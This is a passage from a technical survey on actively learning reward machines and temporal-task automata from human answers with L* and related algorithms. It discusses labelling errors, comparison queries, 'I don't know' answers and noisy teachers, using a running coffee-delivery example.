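Another way to avoid asking the person for numbers is to learn a separate automaton for each type of reward. Gaon and Brafman do this for an agent that can tell its rewards apart, for instance a reward for coffee from an equal reward for tea. A human teacher would answer "Does this run earn the coffee reward?" and "Does it earn the tea reward?", and a designer would set the two amounts once. The agent tracks all the automata at once. If the two tasks are independent and need four states each, the learner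 has to find eight states, whereas a single machine for both could need 16. Gaon and Brafman got identical results whether they finished one automaton's queries before another's or alternated between them. A person would find it more convenient to answer both questions after looking at a trace once.

### The labelling function and its errors

All these questions require a labelling function, which takes the agent's state, its action and the resulting state, and returns the set of propositions that are then true. The output can depend on the action. In the treasure hunt of Rens and colleagues, the agent gets the map only if it chooses "buy" in the right cell, and walking through the cell produces a "null" observation that leaves the machine's state unchanged.

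Suppose the labelling function fails to register one particular decoration. The agent fetches coffee, breaks the decoration and reaches the office. The person watching calls the run bad, but the learner records it as "c o", a trace the person has called good before. No automaton over these events can fit both labels, even though the person made no mistake. Parac and colleagues state that traces must preserve enough information to determine the reward and the end of the episode. A missing proposition causes the same problem. If the person minds spilled coffee and the alphabet has no event for spilling, the labels will look contradictory.

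If the person reads traces of named events instead, sensor errors cannot corrupt the labels, but they still affect the agent when it uses the finished machine. If a sensor misses the coffee, a correct machine stays in "no coffee yet" and gives no reward for a correct delivery. Even a labelling function that is 99% accurate at each step, with independent errors, labels an entire 100-step run correctly only about 37% of the time.

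Parac and colleagues address this problem for machines learned from an agent's own runs. Their method, Prob-IRM, computes how probable each event is given the sensor readings, and gives less weight to uncertain runs when it fits the reward machine. In their simulated tests, agents using it did about as well as agents with handcrafted machines. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) learn the machine without a given labelling function, using raw states and information about a policy in small grid worlds. Neither approach uses a human teacher, and a person who answers L*'s questions still needs named events to talk about.

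### How the alphabet grows

Since several propositions can be true at once, each letter of the alphabet is a set of propositions. With p propositions there are 2ᵖ letters, and L* needs an arrow for each letter from every state. The table below gives the number of cells in an observation table for a four-state machine, with one row for each state and one for each further one-letter extension. The counts for yes-or-no labels use three suffixes, as in the coffee task, and those for outputs use only the starting columns, one per letter.

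| Propositions | Letters | Cells with yes-or-no labels | Cells with outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 51 | 68 |
| 4 | 16 | 195 | 1,040 |
| 6 | 64 | 771 | 16,448 |

The output table grows with the square of the alphabet's size, because each letter adds both rows and columns. L#'s bound is only proportional to the number of letters, but that number still doubles with each new proposition.

Often, most of these sets never occur. The office gridworld of Toro Icarte and colleagues has eight propositions and therefore 256 possible letters. But each proposition stands for a marked location and the agent is in one place at a time, so only nine letters can occur: the eight single propositions and the empty set. Rens and colleagues restrict their machines to single observations and acknowledge that this rules out arrows that depend on combinations.

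A symbolic automaton still reads combinations of propositions, but its arrows are labelled with conditions instead of individual combinations. From "carrying coffee", three arrows are enough however many propositions there are: "x" leads to "broken", "o and not x" leads to "delivered", and every other combination leaves the state unchanged. *Learning Regular Languages over Large Ordered Alphabets* (2015) presents a version of L* for such automata, and the algorithm's complexity does not depend on the size of the alphabet.

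The learner still has to find the conditions. The algorithm of Irie and colleagues starts with a single letter, guesses conditions that cover all the others, and adds a letter to its working set when a counterexample contains it. They call the letters it eventually needs "essential". The algorithm needs at most one equivalence query per state plus one per essential letter, whereas ordinary L* needs at most one per state. To learn a model of a Mars helicopter, it used 36 equivalence queries and 6,516 output queries, and a program with access to the target answered them all. Symbolic learning thus replaces some output queries, which people can answer, with equivalence queries, which they usually cannot.

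Some symbolic learners also require particular counterexamples. Hagedorn, Muñoz and colleagues (2025) report in *Active Learning of Symbolic Automata Over Rational Numbers* that existing methods assume the teacher always returns the first counterexample in dictionary order, which is an unnatural demand on a person. Their algorithm accepts any counterexample, for conditions that compare one number with thresholds, such as a temperature above 13 degrees. *Inferring Symbolic Automata* (2021) gives what it describes as the first negative result on learning symbolic automata with membership and equivalence queries. Membership queries alone can fail when an arrow applies to very few inputs. If it applies to only one of the 64 subsets of six propositions, the learner may try 63 wrong subsets before finding it.

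### How a trace reaches the person

L* forms each question by joining a prefix to a suffix, without checking whether the resulting sequence of events could happen. If the input symbols are sets of propositions, the person will get questions about collecting coffee and reaching the office in the same step, which is impossible when each cell of the map has at most one mark. If episodes end at the delivery, the person will also get questions about events after it. Other questions, such as the one about an agent that breaks three decorations in a row and does nothing else, describe behavior that is possible but strange.

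A program can show any of these traces as text, but the person must then imagine the run without details that might affect their judgement, such as how long the agent took. A video or simulation supplies these details, but the learner first needs a run that produces exactly the requested events. When actions have uncertain effects, finding such a run is a planning problem. Rens and colleagues solve it for an agent that collects its own answers, and the same computation could produce a demonstration for a person. The agent follows the strategy with the highest probability α of producing the trace and restarts whenever a wrong event occurs. It succeeds within n attempts with probability 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ, so at α = 0.3, ten attempts are enough about 97% of the time. If the trace is impossible, α is 0 and the agent never succeeds.

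A person who reads an impossible trace can apply the rule literally or reject the trace because it could not happen, and the choice affects what L* learns. Suppose a taxi's task is to deliver a passenger, and the events are pickup and delivery. If the person applies the rule literally, the automaton needs two states, "not delivered" and "delivered". If the person also rejects every trace in which a delivery comes before the first pickup, the automaton needs four, because it has to represent a fact about taxis as well as the task. Either policy works, but mixing them gives inconsistent labels.

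The learner could instead ask only about feasible traces, but this leaves cells of the L* table empty, which brings back the hard problem of filling them. To fill them, Gaon and Brafman's agent records a trace as negative if it cannot reproduce the trace after a fixed number of attempts. This lets L* continue, but it can add states, as the strict taxi passenger does, and it mislabels good traces that are merely difficult to produce.

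Roy and Huang, who learn formulas rather than automata, tested both kinds of trace with a simulated teacher. Their "free" traces allow any sequence of events. When it compared every remaining candidate, their learner needed an average of 16.2 labels for 20 targets with free traces and 12.5 for 16 targets in simulated environments. The two sets of targets differ, and only the first includes formulas of the largest size, so the gap does not measure the benefit of feasibility. For targets of size 5, the averages were closer, at 15.7 and 14.0.

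Asking only about feasible traces also weakens the result. In the taxi environment, "eventually deliver" and "eventually pick up and then deliver" agree on every feasible trace, so no such question can distinguish them. Roy and Huang's learner always found a formula that was correct in its environment, but it returned the target formula itself, up to notation, in only 30 of 80 runs, compared with 85 of 100 for free traces. The difference matters if the agent later moves to an environment where the two formulas disagree, such as one where some parcels are already on board. Feasible traces are therefore better when a person has to watch the runs and the environment will stay the same, while free traces are better when the rule has to hold in other environments.

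### Why L* does not learn formulas

A temporal task can also take the form of a formula in LTLf, linear temporal logic on finite traces. Its main operators are X ("at the next step"), F ("eventually"), G ("always") and U ("until"). With ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", the coffee task is

F(c ∧ X F o) ∧ G ¬x.

In words, the agent collects coffee at some step, reaches the office at a later step, and never steps on a decoration.

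Every LTLf formula has an equivalent DFA, which can be found by formula progression, a method Roy and Huang use to compare candidates. After each event, the method rewrites the formula into what the rest of the trace must satisfy. For the coffee task, c at the start leaves F o ∧ G ¬x, a later o leaves G ¬x, and any x leaves "false". These three formulas and the original correspond to the four states of the DFA. The automaton can be doubly exponential in the size of the formula, so a short formula may describe a task that would take L* a great many questions.

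Not every DFA can be translated back into LTLf. For example, a two-state DFA can check whether the agent has collected an even number of coffees, but no LTLf formula can. Gaon and Brafman note that a richer logic, LDLf, can express everything a DFA can recognise.

Even when LTLf can express a task, the Myhill–Nerode theorem does not directly give the formula. L* adds a state when it finds a new row in the observation table, but rows do not correspond to parts of a formula in the same way. When the learner discovers that a broken decoration needs its own state, the table does not show that the missing part is "G ¬x", and many differently built formulas describe the same set of traces. One could learn the DFA first and then translate it, but the resulting formula may be long and hard to read, and an intermediate hypothesis may have no equivalent formula. Learners of LTLf therefore usually search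 through candidate formulas, and some choose questions that separate one candidate from another.

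## How reliably people label traces, and whether comparisons are easier

A single wrong label can make L* produce an automaton that has the right number of states and fits every answer but describes a different task. Suppose the person in the coffee example answers 42 of the 43 membership queries correctly but rejects "c c o", in which the agent collects coffee twice and then reaches the office. The wrong label appears in two cells of the final observation table, because "c c o" is both "c c" followed by "o" and "c" followed by "c o". The rows below give the cells for the suffixes λ, "o" and "c o", in that order.

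| Prefix | Correct row | Row with the wrong label | Resulting state |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 | no coffee yet |
| c | 0 1 1 | 0 1 0 | carrying coffee |
| c o | 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 | delivered |
| x | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | broken |
| c c | 0 1 1 | 0 0 1 | no coffee yet (should be carrying coffee) |

The table still has four distinct rows and is closed and consistent, so L* builds its hypothesis as usual. But "c c" now has the same row as λ, so the arrow for c leads from "carrying coffee" back to "no coffee yet". A second coffee therefore undoes the first, and a third restores it. The person's correct answer to "c c c o" seems to confirm this rule. An agent trained on this automaton could still learn to fetch one coffee and deliver it, but it would get no reward for the delivery if it stepped on the coffee machine twice along the way.

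A perfect answer to the equivalence query would reveal the mistake with a counterexample such as "o c c o". But L* cannot revise the label of "c c o", so it has to fit both labels. The smallest automaton that rejects "c c o" and classifies every other trace correctly has eight states, twice as many as the task needs. If nobody can answer the equivalence query, L* keeps the four-state version until a test happens to include a trace it misclassifies.

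The table-based version of L* that uses the fewest questions needs 29 for the coffee task. If each answer has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, all 29 are right in only 23% of runs. The person has to keep the error rate below about 2.4% to have an even chance of answering every question correctly.

### Slips and settled misjudgements

The person may have rejected "c c o" because they misread it, in which case they will probably accept it if the learner asks again later. With an independent error rate of 10%, two answers to the same question disagree 18% of the time and are both wrong only 1% of the time, so asking twice catches most slips. Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997), in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, call such errors non-persistent and point out that a learner can make any error persistent by storing the first answer and reusing it. Learning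 programs that reuse every stored answer therefore can't detect a slip by asking again.

The person may instead believe that collecting a second coffee spoils the order, or may have misunderstood what the events mean. They will then reject "c c o" every time, so repeating the question only makes the wrong label look more certain. To detect the error, the learner has to compare answers to related questions. Someone who rejects "c c o" but accepts "o c c o" and "c c o o" is probably not following any rule they would defend. Some algorithms use such relations between answers to tolerate errors, but they need extra questions or stronger assumptions.

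### What experiments with people have found

No published experiment seems to have asked people L*'s own questions about a temporal task. The available evidence comes from people answering similar questions about images, robot movements, short tasks and data.

In the oldest attempt, in 1992, Lang and Baum tried to teach a program to recognise handwritten digits with an algorithm that learns neural networks from examples and membership queries. According to Angluin and colleagues, the algorithm typically generated a random-looking blur midway between a "5" and a "7" for people to label. People gave very inconsistent answers, and the attempt failed. Angluin and colleagues add that such inconsistency is normal, since psychologists have found that people are generally inconsistent about exactly where the boundary of a concept lies. They don't report the number of participants or an error rate.

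Traces of named events don't blur in this way, because no event lies halfway between collecting coffee and reaching the office. But some of L*'s questions still concern traces that the person has never decided how to label. Someone who wants coffee and dislikes broken decorations may have no firm view on a run that delivers the coffee and then breaks a decoration. Longer traces can contain more of these undecided points.

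People answer questions about ordinary movements quickly. In *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2012) had 18 people teach a humanoid robot to pour cereal, salt a salad and pour soda. After two demonstrations of each skill, the robot asked two scripted questions. For the cereal, it performed a pouring motion and asked whether it could pour like that, which amounts to a membership query about a movement. For the salt, it asked for another demonstration, and for the soda, it asked about one feature of the movement, such as the height of the bottle. Participants took an average of 3.3 seconds to answer the question about the whole motion, 7.2 for a feature and 24.1 for a demonstration. Ten of the 18 ranked the question about the motion as the easiest, but the differences in ranking were not statistically significant. The robot also asked each type of question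 about only one skill, so some of the difference may be due to the skill.

The robot took 14 seconds to show the motion, which was most of the time each question took. At that rate, 29 questions would take a little over eight minutes, and more with longer traces. Cakmak and Thomaz did not measure whether the answers were right. One participant said yes to the robot but noted in the questionnaire that the answer held only for a full box of cereal, a condition that a yes-or-no label can't record.

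Cakmak and Thomaz suggest that a robot could perform a skill in segments and ask after each one whether it was right so far. With a long trace, the person would then not have to remember an early accident until the end. Judging whether a run is right so far differs from judging membership, because a run that has only collected coffee is right so far but incomplete. It is closer to marking the moment when the task is completed or ruined, a method that reduced the number of questions for the coffee task to seven.

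*Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020) came closest to the setting of L*, because its participants judged complete executions of a temporal task. The robot had to set a dinner table with up to five objects, and kept a probability for each of many candidate temporal logic formulas. Fifteen people taught it in person and 12 by remote control. Each gave two demonstrations and then assessed three executions, which the robot chose because their acceptability was most uncertain under its probabilities.

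Twenty-one participants had to teach the robot to place all five objects, with the dinner plate, small plate and bowl in that order. The other six had to teach a less restrictive task, in which the dinner plate came before the bowl, the knife and fork were optional and the small plate was forbidden. In three final test runs per participant, the robot never set the table incorrectly. Its most likely formula was exactly right for 14 of the 21 on the first task and two of the six on the second.

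These results are encouraging for short sequences, but they don't include an error rate for labels. The robot's calculations treated every assessment as correct, and each person gave only three. An execution had at most five events, none of which could occur twice, so a question like "c c o" could not come up. The successful test runs are also weak evidence that the labels were right, because in 11 of the 27 cases the robot set the table properly even though its most likely formula was wrong.

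### Choosing a description instead of labelling an example

Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026) did measure accuracy in *Choose, Don't Label*. Their tool, Socrates, searches many candidate programs for the one a user wants. Earlier tools show the user an input, such as a table or a photograph, and ask for the right output. Socrates describes a situation in words and offers a few possible outcomes, each fitting a different group of candidates. When the user picks one, the tool discards the other groups.

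Eighteen computer science students answered both kinds of question in three of four domains. They first read a short description of the task, so the researchers knew which answers were right.

| Domain | Correct, multiple choice | Correct, input–output | Seconds, multiple choice | Seconds, input–output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transforming tables | 93.8% | 86.7% | 60.5 | 98.8 |
| Restructuring nested data | 77.8% | 54.1% | 59.9 | 70.5 |
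| Editing images | 88.2% | 57.9% | 45.5 | 38.6 |
| Searching images | 92.3% | 57.8% | 25.6 | 21.2 |
| Overall | 88.5% | 64.1% | 48.2 | 55.9 |

The overall gain in accuracy was statistically significant. The difference in time was significant only for tables, where participants had to type the output by hand. Image search is the closest of the four to labelling traces, because the program has to pick out images with a certain property, such as a dog next to a cat. When answering input–output questions about images, participants often misidentified or overlooked objects. Someone reading a long trace could overlook a broken decoration in the same way, though the experiment included no event sequences.

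A multiple-choice question about the coffee task might ask whether an agent that collects two coffees and then reaches the office has made a valid delivery, needs another coffee first, or has failed the task. One answer would label "c c o" and many longer traces at once, and anyone who picked the second option would have to endorse the strange rule that L* inferred from a single wrong label. People also seem to think about tasks in these general terms. In another experiment by Cakmak and Thomaz, 12 people learned tasks from videos and could ask whatever they liked. Of their questions, 82% were about a general feature of the task, and only 14% were about whether an action or a complete attempt was correct.

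Standard L* cannot use multiple-choice questions because it has no list of candidates to divide into groups. Socrates starts from a finite list, which always included the right program in the experiments. An accuracy of 88.5% would still be too low for L*. If errors were independent, a person that accurate would answer 29 questions in a row correctly only about 3% of the time, so multiple choice would have to reduce the number of questions as well as the errors.

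### Comparing two traces

Another proposal is to ask the person which of two traces is better. *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries* (Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2025) argues that people make fewer mistakes with such comparisons than with membership queries, and cites three earlier studies. Two of these, to judge by their titles, set comparisons against graded ratings on Likert scales. Choosing between two items may well be easier than rating one from 1 to 7, but a membership query requires only a yes or a no, so it remains an open question whether people compare traces more reliably than they accept or reject them.

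To learn an automaton from comparisons, the learner has to know how they relate to membership. Shah and colleagues assume "membership-respecting preferences", which means that the person never prefers a bad trace to a good one. Let φ(x) be 1 if trace x is good and 0 if it is bad, and let x ⪯ y mean that y is at least as good as x. The condition is then

x ⪯ y ⟹ φ(x) ≤ φ(y).

A person comparing traces x and y can give four answers. If they prefer y, the learner can rule out that x is good and y is bad. If they prefer x, it can rule out the reverse. If they find the two equally good, both must have the same label. If they cannot compare them, the learner gains no information.

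In the coffee task, the learner could ask the person to compare "c c o" with "c o", which is already labeled good. If the person finds them equally good, "c c o" must be good too. If they prefer "c o" because the second coffee was a waste, the label of "c c o" is still unknown. The same person might have answered a membership query by rejecting "c c o" to express mild disapproval, and L* would have built a rule on that answer.

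But comparisons cannot replace labels entirely. Suppose the person ranks "c" lowest, "c c o" in the middle and "c o" highest. This ranking fits both the correct automaton, in which "c c o" is good, and one in which a second coffee undoes the first. The ranking does not show where the good traces begin, so the learner can only tell the two automata apart by asking a membership query about "c c o". If the learner knew the complete ranking of a set of traces, it could find the boundary by repeatedly asking for the label of the middle remaining trace. For 29 traces this takes five labels, but sorting them first takes at least 103 comparisons in the worst case if no two are tied. The labels the learner still needs also tend to be for traces near the boundary, where people are least consistent.

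The condition can fail if the person attends to only part of what matters. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), 12 people compared simulated runs of a robot arm carrying a mug of coffee. The arm was supposed to keep the mug upright, stay close to the table and avoid a laptop and a person. In half of the experimental conditions, a message told participants which of these features the robot was unsure about and asked them to focus on it. With this message, the robot learned a significantly better reward function from ten comparisons per task, and participants found the questions easier. However, one participant was unsure how much weight to give the named feature against the others.

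This advice suits a learner that estimates a separate weight for each feature. In the coffee task, it could lead the person to prefer a run that delivers the coffee and breaks a decoration over one that does neither. That answer would do no harm, because both runs are bad. But a person told to watch only the decorations might rank an idle run equal to a successful delivery, and the learner would conclude that both have the same label.

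### How many comparisons a label is worth

Shah and colleagues let the designer decide how much effort each type of question costs. The learner tries to keep down the total

a · (number of membership queries) + b · (number of comparisons),

where a and b are fixed costs. In each round, it takes a few candidate automata that fit the answers so far and looks for traces on which they disagree. From these traces it picks the membership query and the comparison that would eliminate the most candidates in the worst case. To choose between the two, it weighs their costs against the share of candidates likely to remain. It also keeps track of how useful past questions were, so a person who often says "I can't compare these" will get more membership queries.

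In the main experiment, a robot moving among coloured tiles started with the rules that it must avoid lava and reach a recharging tile, and had to learn that after getting wet it must visit a dryer before recharging. A simulated teacher answered equivalence queries as well as membership queries and comparisons. Its answers came from a randomly generated ranking consistent with membership, and it left about a tenth of the comparisons undecided. The experiment fixed the penalty for a comparison at 1 and raised the penalty for a membership query from 1 to 2, 4 and 8. At each doubling, the learner asked fewer membership queries, and each one it saved required an average of 2.03 additional comparisons. A version of L* with a discrimination tree needed 11 membership queries and two equivalence queries in addition to the starting rules. The new learner could manage with fewer than 11 membership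 queries once their penalty was four times that of comparisons, but it asked more questions overall.

The number of comparisons needed to replace one membership query depends heavily on the target. Shah and colleagues also tested the method on the seven Tomita languages, a standard set of small languages over 0 and 1, and designed the teacher's ranking by hand to make comparisons more informative. The table gives averages over 20 runs in which a membership query had a weight of 8 and a comparison a weight of 1. The last two columns give the weighted totals, excluding equivalence queries, whose number was the same for both methods.

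| Language | Labels, without comparisons | Labels, with comparisons | Comparisons | Cost without comparisons | Cost with comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 28.8 | 27.8 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 3.5 | 8.1 | 56.0 | 36.1 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 2.7 | 15.9 | 58.4 | 37.5 |
| 4 | 16.6 | 6.8 | 84.3 | 132.8 | 138.7 |
| 5 | 11.4 | 4.2 | 9.1 | 91.2 | 42.7 |
| 6 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 4.1 | 53.6 | 47.3 |
| 7 | 18.7 | 12.2 | 78.7 | 149.6 | 176.3 |

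When each comparison is counted as one eighth of a label, using comparisons cut the weighted total by more than half for language 5. It raised the total for languages 4 and 7, which needed the most labels to begin with. Language 4 is a simple temporal rule that forbids more than two 0s in a row, and its 84 comparisons replaced about ten labels.

The ratio of 8 also favors comparisons too much, because a person has to follow both traces to compare them. Cakmak and Thomaz's robot, for example, would need 28 seconds to show two pouring motions for comparison, instead of 14 to show one. When following the trace takes most of the effort, a comparison could take twice as much effort as a label, and the learner would do best to ask only for labels. Comparisons are worthwhile when the traces are short but hard to judge, or when people make so many fewer mistakes with them that the extra questions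 are justified. Measuring the effort and error rates would require an experiment with people, and Shah and colleagues used only simulated teachers.

Comparisons can expose some mistakes, an advantage that doesn't depend on how much effort they take. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, at least one answer must be a mistake, and the learner can detect the conflict without repeating a question. In the coffee example, L* had no such check on the answer for "c c o".

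REMAP, Hsiung and colleagues' algorithm, uses no membership queries. It keeps the observation table of L* but fills the cells with variables instead of labels. It asks the teacher to compare traces, sorts them by the answers, and gives two traces the same variable if the teacher ranks them equal. Once the table is closed and consistent, a constraint solver assigns the variables outputs that fit the ranking. The comparisons give only the order of the outputs, so REMAP still needs equivalence queries, and in the version that Hsiung and colleagues analyse, each counterexample must include its correct output. For an automaton with n states and q possible outputs, it needs at most n + q − 1 equivalence queries, or five for the coffee task, one more than the bound for L*. It also requires a stricter kind of preference, since the teacher must rank two traces equal whenever their outputs are equal.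 A person who prefers "c o" to "c c o" because of the wasted coffee would break this rule. With exact equivalence queries, REMAP learned the correct reward machine for all 14 tasks that Hsiung and colleagues tested, but the teacher was a program that never contradicted itself.

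## Learning from a teacher who errs or does not know

L* cannot record "I don't know" as an answer or change a label it has already recorded. These two problems need separate fixes because the learner can identify which answers are missing, but it can't detect a wrong answer until something contradicts it.

### A blank in the table

Suppose the person in the coffee task has never considered what should happen if the agent delivers the coffee and then breaks a decoration. When the learner asks about "c o x", the person replies "I don't know", and the learner records a question mark in the observation table as a third value. In the final table, the row for "c o x" also has cells for "c o x o" and "c o x c o", and the effect of the question mark depends on the person's answers for those two sequences.

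| Missing answers | Row of "c o x" | States it could belong to |
|---|---|---|
| "c o x" only | ? 0 0 | broken |
| All three | ? ? ? | no coffee yet, carrying coffee, delivered, broken |

If only the first answer is missing, the learner can still fill in a 0, because 0 0 0 is the only row among those that already represent states that matches the known answers. A 1 would create a fifth state for no reason.

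If all three are missing, the row fits all four states, although no two of those states have the same row. Merging equal rows works in L* because two rows that equal a third also equal each other. But a row with blanks can fit two rows that conflict with each other, so the learner has to choose which rows to merge. If the person has no view on any late accident, four four-state automata fit everything they have said. These differ only in where x leads from "delivered". A late accident may change nothing, ruin the task, require the agent to deliver a second coffee, or only require it to visit the office again.

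Angluin and colleagues distinguish two standards for such cases. Under the "nonstrict" standard, the learner may classify unanswered traces as it likes, treating them as borderline cases whose labels don't matter. Under the "strict" standard, the automaton must classify them correctly too, and the learner has to rely on counterexamples. The nonstrict standard suits a person who says "I don't know" because either outcome is fine, but not someone who cares about decorations and can't tell from the trace whether this one was valuable. A program can distinguish these two people only if it offers a separate reply for each meaning.

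### Separating known good traces from known bad ones

Most learners that accept blanks look for a separating automaton, a term used in *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata* (Laumen, Snel and Vaandrager, 2026). It accepts every trace the teacher calls good, rejects every trace the teacher calls bad, and may do either with the rest. A validity query replaces the equivalence query, and the teacher objects only if the hypothesis mislabels a trace whose label is known. All four automata above would pass. A person would still have to check an automaton, though.

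Finding a smallest separating automaton is NP-hard because passive learning is a special case of it. If the teacher labels a fixed, finite set of traces and answers "I don't know" to every other question, the learner has to find the smallest automaton that fits those labels, which is itself NP-hard.

A learner can also deal with a blank by trying both labels. Angluin and colleagues describe one that splits into two copies at each "I don't know", one assuming that the trace is good and the other that it is bad, with all copies sharing the teacher's answers. If the original learner needs at most m queries of both kinds and the teacher leaves ℓ of them blank, the new one needs at most

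2^ℓ · (m − ℓ + 1) + ℓ − 1.

The table-based run that used the fewest queries on the coffee task took 32, including three equivalence queries. If a learner needs at most 32 queries when there are no blank answers, the bound rises to 64 with one blank answer, 242 with three and 900 with five. Angluin and colleagues also constructed a learning problem, not about automata, that requires almost as many queries as the bound allows.

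### Learners that work around blanks

Grinchtein and Leucker (2006), in *Learning Finite-State Machines from Inexperienced Teachers*, considered teachers who cannot answer because part of the target is unspecified or unobservable. *Learning Minimal Deterministic Automata from Inexperienced Teachers*, a 2012 survey by Leucker and Neider, adds that an answer may require too many resources. That would include a person who could work out the label of a 40-event trace but declines because of the effort.

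If "don't know" is treated as a third output, L* works almost unchanged and learns a three-valued automaton, which a program can then shrink without asking more questions. For the coffee task, this automaton has a fifth state, "delivered, then broken", whose output is "don't know". The automaton shows a designer exactly where the person gave no answer. In a model that Angluin and colleagues attribute to Michael Frazier and co-workers, the goal is to learn this three-valued automaton. The model requires a "consistently ignorant" teacher, who may not say "I don't know" when their other answers already imply the label. The drawback is that the learner has to find exactly which questions the person can't answer, and representing this can take many more states than the task.

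Moeller, Wiener and colleagues (2023) instead use a constraint solver to fill in the missing table entries. Their teacher may know only a finite number of test results, and must answer validity queries. Stan, Pommellet and Jacquot (2026) explain in *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher* that the learner keeps a queue of incomplete tables. It takes a table from the queue and uses the solver to look for labels that let the table define an automaton. If none exist, it uses the contradiction to choose which prefixes to add, and puts one or more enlarged tables in the queue. The algorithm produces a smallest separating automaton.

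Stan and colleagues let the teacher give partial information about a trace they cannot label, in the form "if this trace is good, so is that one". The learner can name other traces for the teacher to relate it to. A teacher who doesn't know whether a late accident matters may still be sure that a second delivery would not make up for it, and could say that if "c o x c o" is good, so is "c o x". This eliminates the two of the four automata in which the agent can recover by making another delivery or returning to the office. In the remaining two, which are the sensible ones, a late accident either changes nothing or ruins the task. The teacher could give the same information by preferring "c o x" to "c o x c o", provided they never prefer a bad trace to a good one.

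Stan and colleagues' learner keeps a single table and encodes all the uncertainty in one constraint problem, so it never splits or queues tables. However, it does not guarantee a smallest automaton. They designed it for proving that distributed systems are safe, where any valid answer is enough. A needlessly large automaton is a greater disadvantage in a task description, since it may contain distinctions the person never made.

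The learner of Laumen and colleagues restores the guarantee of minimality. It extends L#, which stores answers in a tree of traces instead of a table. If the teacher can't answer a question meant to decide which state a prefix belongs to, the learner can try another continuation from anywhere in the tree, whereas a learner that uses a table can try only the suffixes in the table's columns. Once it runs out of such questions, it asks a solver whether any automaton with n states fits the tree. If none does, it raises n by one. Otherwise, it asks the teacher whether the solver's automaton is correct. Since n rises only when no automaton of that size fits, the first automaton the teacher accepts has as few states as possible. The proven upper bounds on the number of queries of both kinds are exponential in the size of that automaton.

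This learner finished 1,805 of 1,900 benchmarks within 200 seconds each, while the learner of Moeller and colleagues finished 1,073. The benchmarks were made from random automata of 4 to 23 states, and the teacher was a program that knew the labels of only 20 random strings of length 30 and their prefixes.

In another of their examples, an online store crashes when a customer adds an item twice and then removes it. An automaton that accepts exactly the crashing sequences needs 20 states, because it must also track logins and logouts. When the teacher left some sequences blank, the learner found a concise automaton that describes only the bug. A person could treat impossible traces the same way. In the taxi task, someone who answers "doesn't apply" whenever a delivery comes before the first pickup would get the two-state automaton instead of the four-state one.

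But the solver also simplifies away anything the person leaves out. If they answered "I don't know" to every trace with a broken decoration, three states would be enough for the coffee task, and the arrows for x could lead to any state.

### Lies that a counterexample exposes

A learner that tolerates wrong answers can also cope with missing ones by filling each blank arbitrarily, so wrong answers are at least as hard to handle. Angluin and colleagues built an artificial problem in which they are much harder. In one version, the learner needs at most 36 queries when the teacher says "I don't know" four times, while a teacher who lies can force it to ask at least 4,844. An "I don't know" button is therefore worth offering if people use it when they would otherwise guess.

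For automata, Angluin and colleagues proved that learning still takes polynomial time when an adversary chooses which membership queries to answer wrongly, provided that all equivalence queries are answered correctly. The time may also grow with L, the number of traces that the teacher lies about plus their total length. The learner runs L* and keeps a list of counterexamples, whose labels it can trust. When a counterexample contradicts an earlier answer, the learner discards everything except the list and starts again. It checks the list before asking any question, so the teacher cannot repeat an exposed lie, and the learner runs L* at most L + 1 times.

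When the person wrongly rejects "c c o", the learner may first receive other counterexamples, such as "o c c o", and add states to fit the wrong answer. If it reaches the eight-state automaton that rejects "c c o" but is right about every other trace, the only counterexample left is "c c o", which exposes the error. The second run then finds the correct four states.

L* relies on equivalence queries, in which the teacher judges whether a hypothesized automaton is correct, and people usually cannot answer them. If the learner instead checks its hypothesis on traces that the same person labels, and that person always wrongly rejects "c c o", the check will confirm the mistake.

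### Asking the same question again

Repetition works against independent slips. Angluin and colleagues credit Yasubumi Sakakibara with the general method, which repeats every query until the right answer is clear with high probability. If each answer is wrong with probability p and the learner takes the majority of r answers, for odd r, the majority is wrong with probability

Σ C(r, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)^(r − i), summed over i from (r + 1)/2 to r,

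where C(r, i) is the number of ways to choose i answers out of r. To get all 29 labels for the coffee task right in at least 95% of runs, this probability must stay below about 0.18% per question.

| Error rate per answer | Repetitions per question | Answers in total | Average total with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 145 | 92 |
| 10% | 9 | 261 | 161 |
| 20% | 19 | 551 | 362 |

With early stopping, the learner moves on as soon as the remaining votes cannot change the majority. Even then, a person who errs 5% of the time must answer about three times as many questions as one who never errs. The calculation assumes that the person judges a trace afresh each time it is repeated. People remember short traces like "c c o" and may repeat their first answer to be consistent, so a program would have to space out the repetitions or present the trace differently.

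### Revising old answers

When engineers learn models of noisy software, they also repeat queries and take a vote, but any error the vote doesn't correct becomes permanent. *Conflict-Aware Active Automata Learning* (Ferreira, Henry and colleagues, 2023) puts a component called the Reviser between the learner and the system. It stores every observation in a tree and answers the learner's queries from there. When a new observation contradicts the tree (a conflict), the Reviser keeps either the most recent or the most frequent version and restarts the learner, which rebuilds its hypothesis from the stored answers without repeating any tests.

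Ferreira and colleagues tested this on models of 36 real systems with 4 to 66 states. A program replaced input or output symbols at random, at three noise levels. (The paper gives these as probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 per symbol in the set-up, but as 0.01%, 0.05% and 0.1% in the results.) Both the new method and the standard one repeated each test at least 5, 10 or 20 times, and continued up to a maximum of 10, 20 or 30 if fewer than 80% of the answers agreed. The new method learned the correct model in 95.5% of runs, compared with 79.5% for the standard one, and often needed fewer repetitions. Each run could use up to 10 million queries, so the results are little evidence of how well the method would work for a learner that can ask a person only a hundred.

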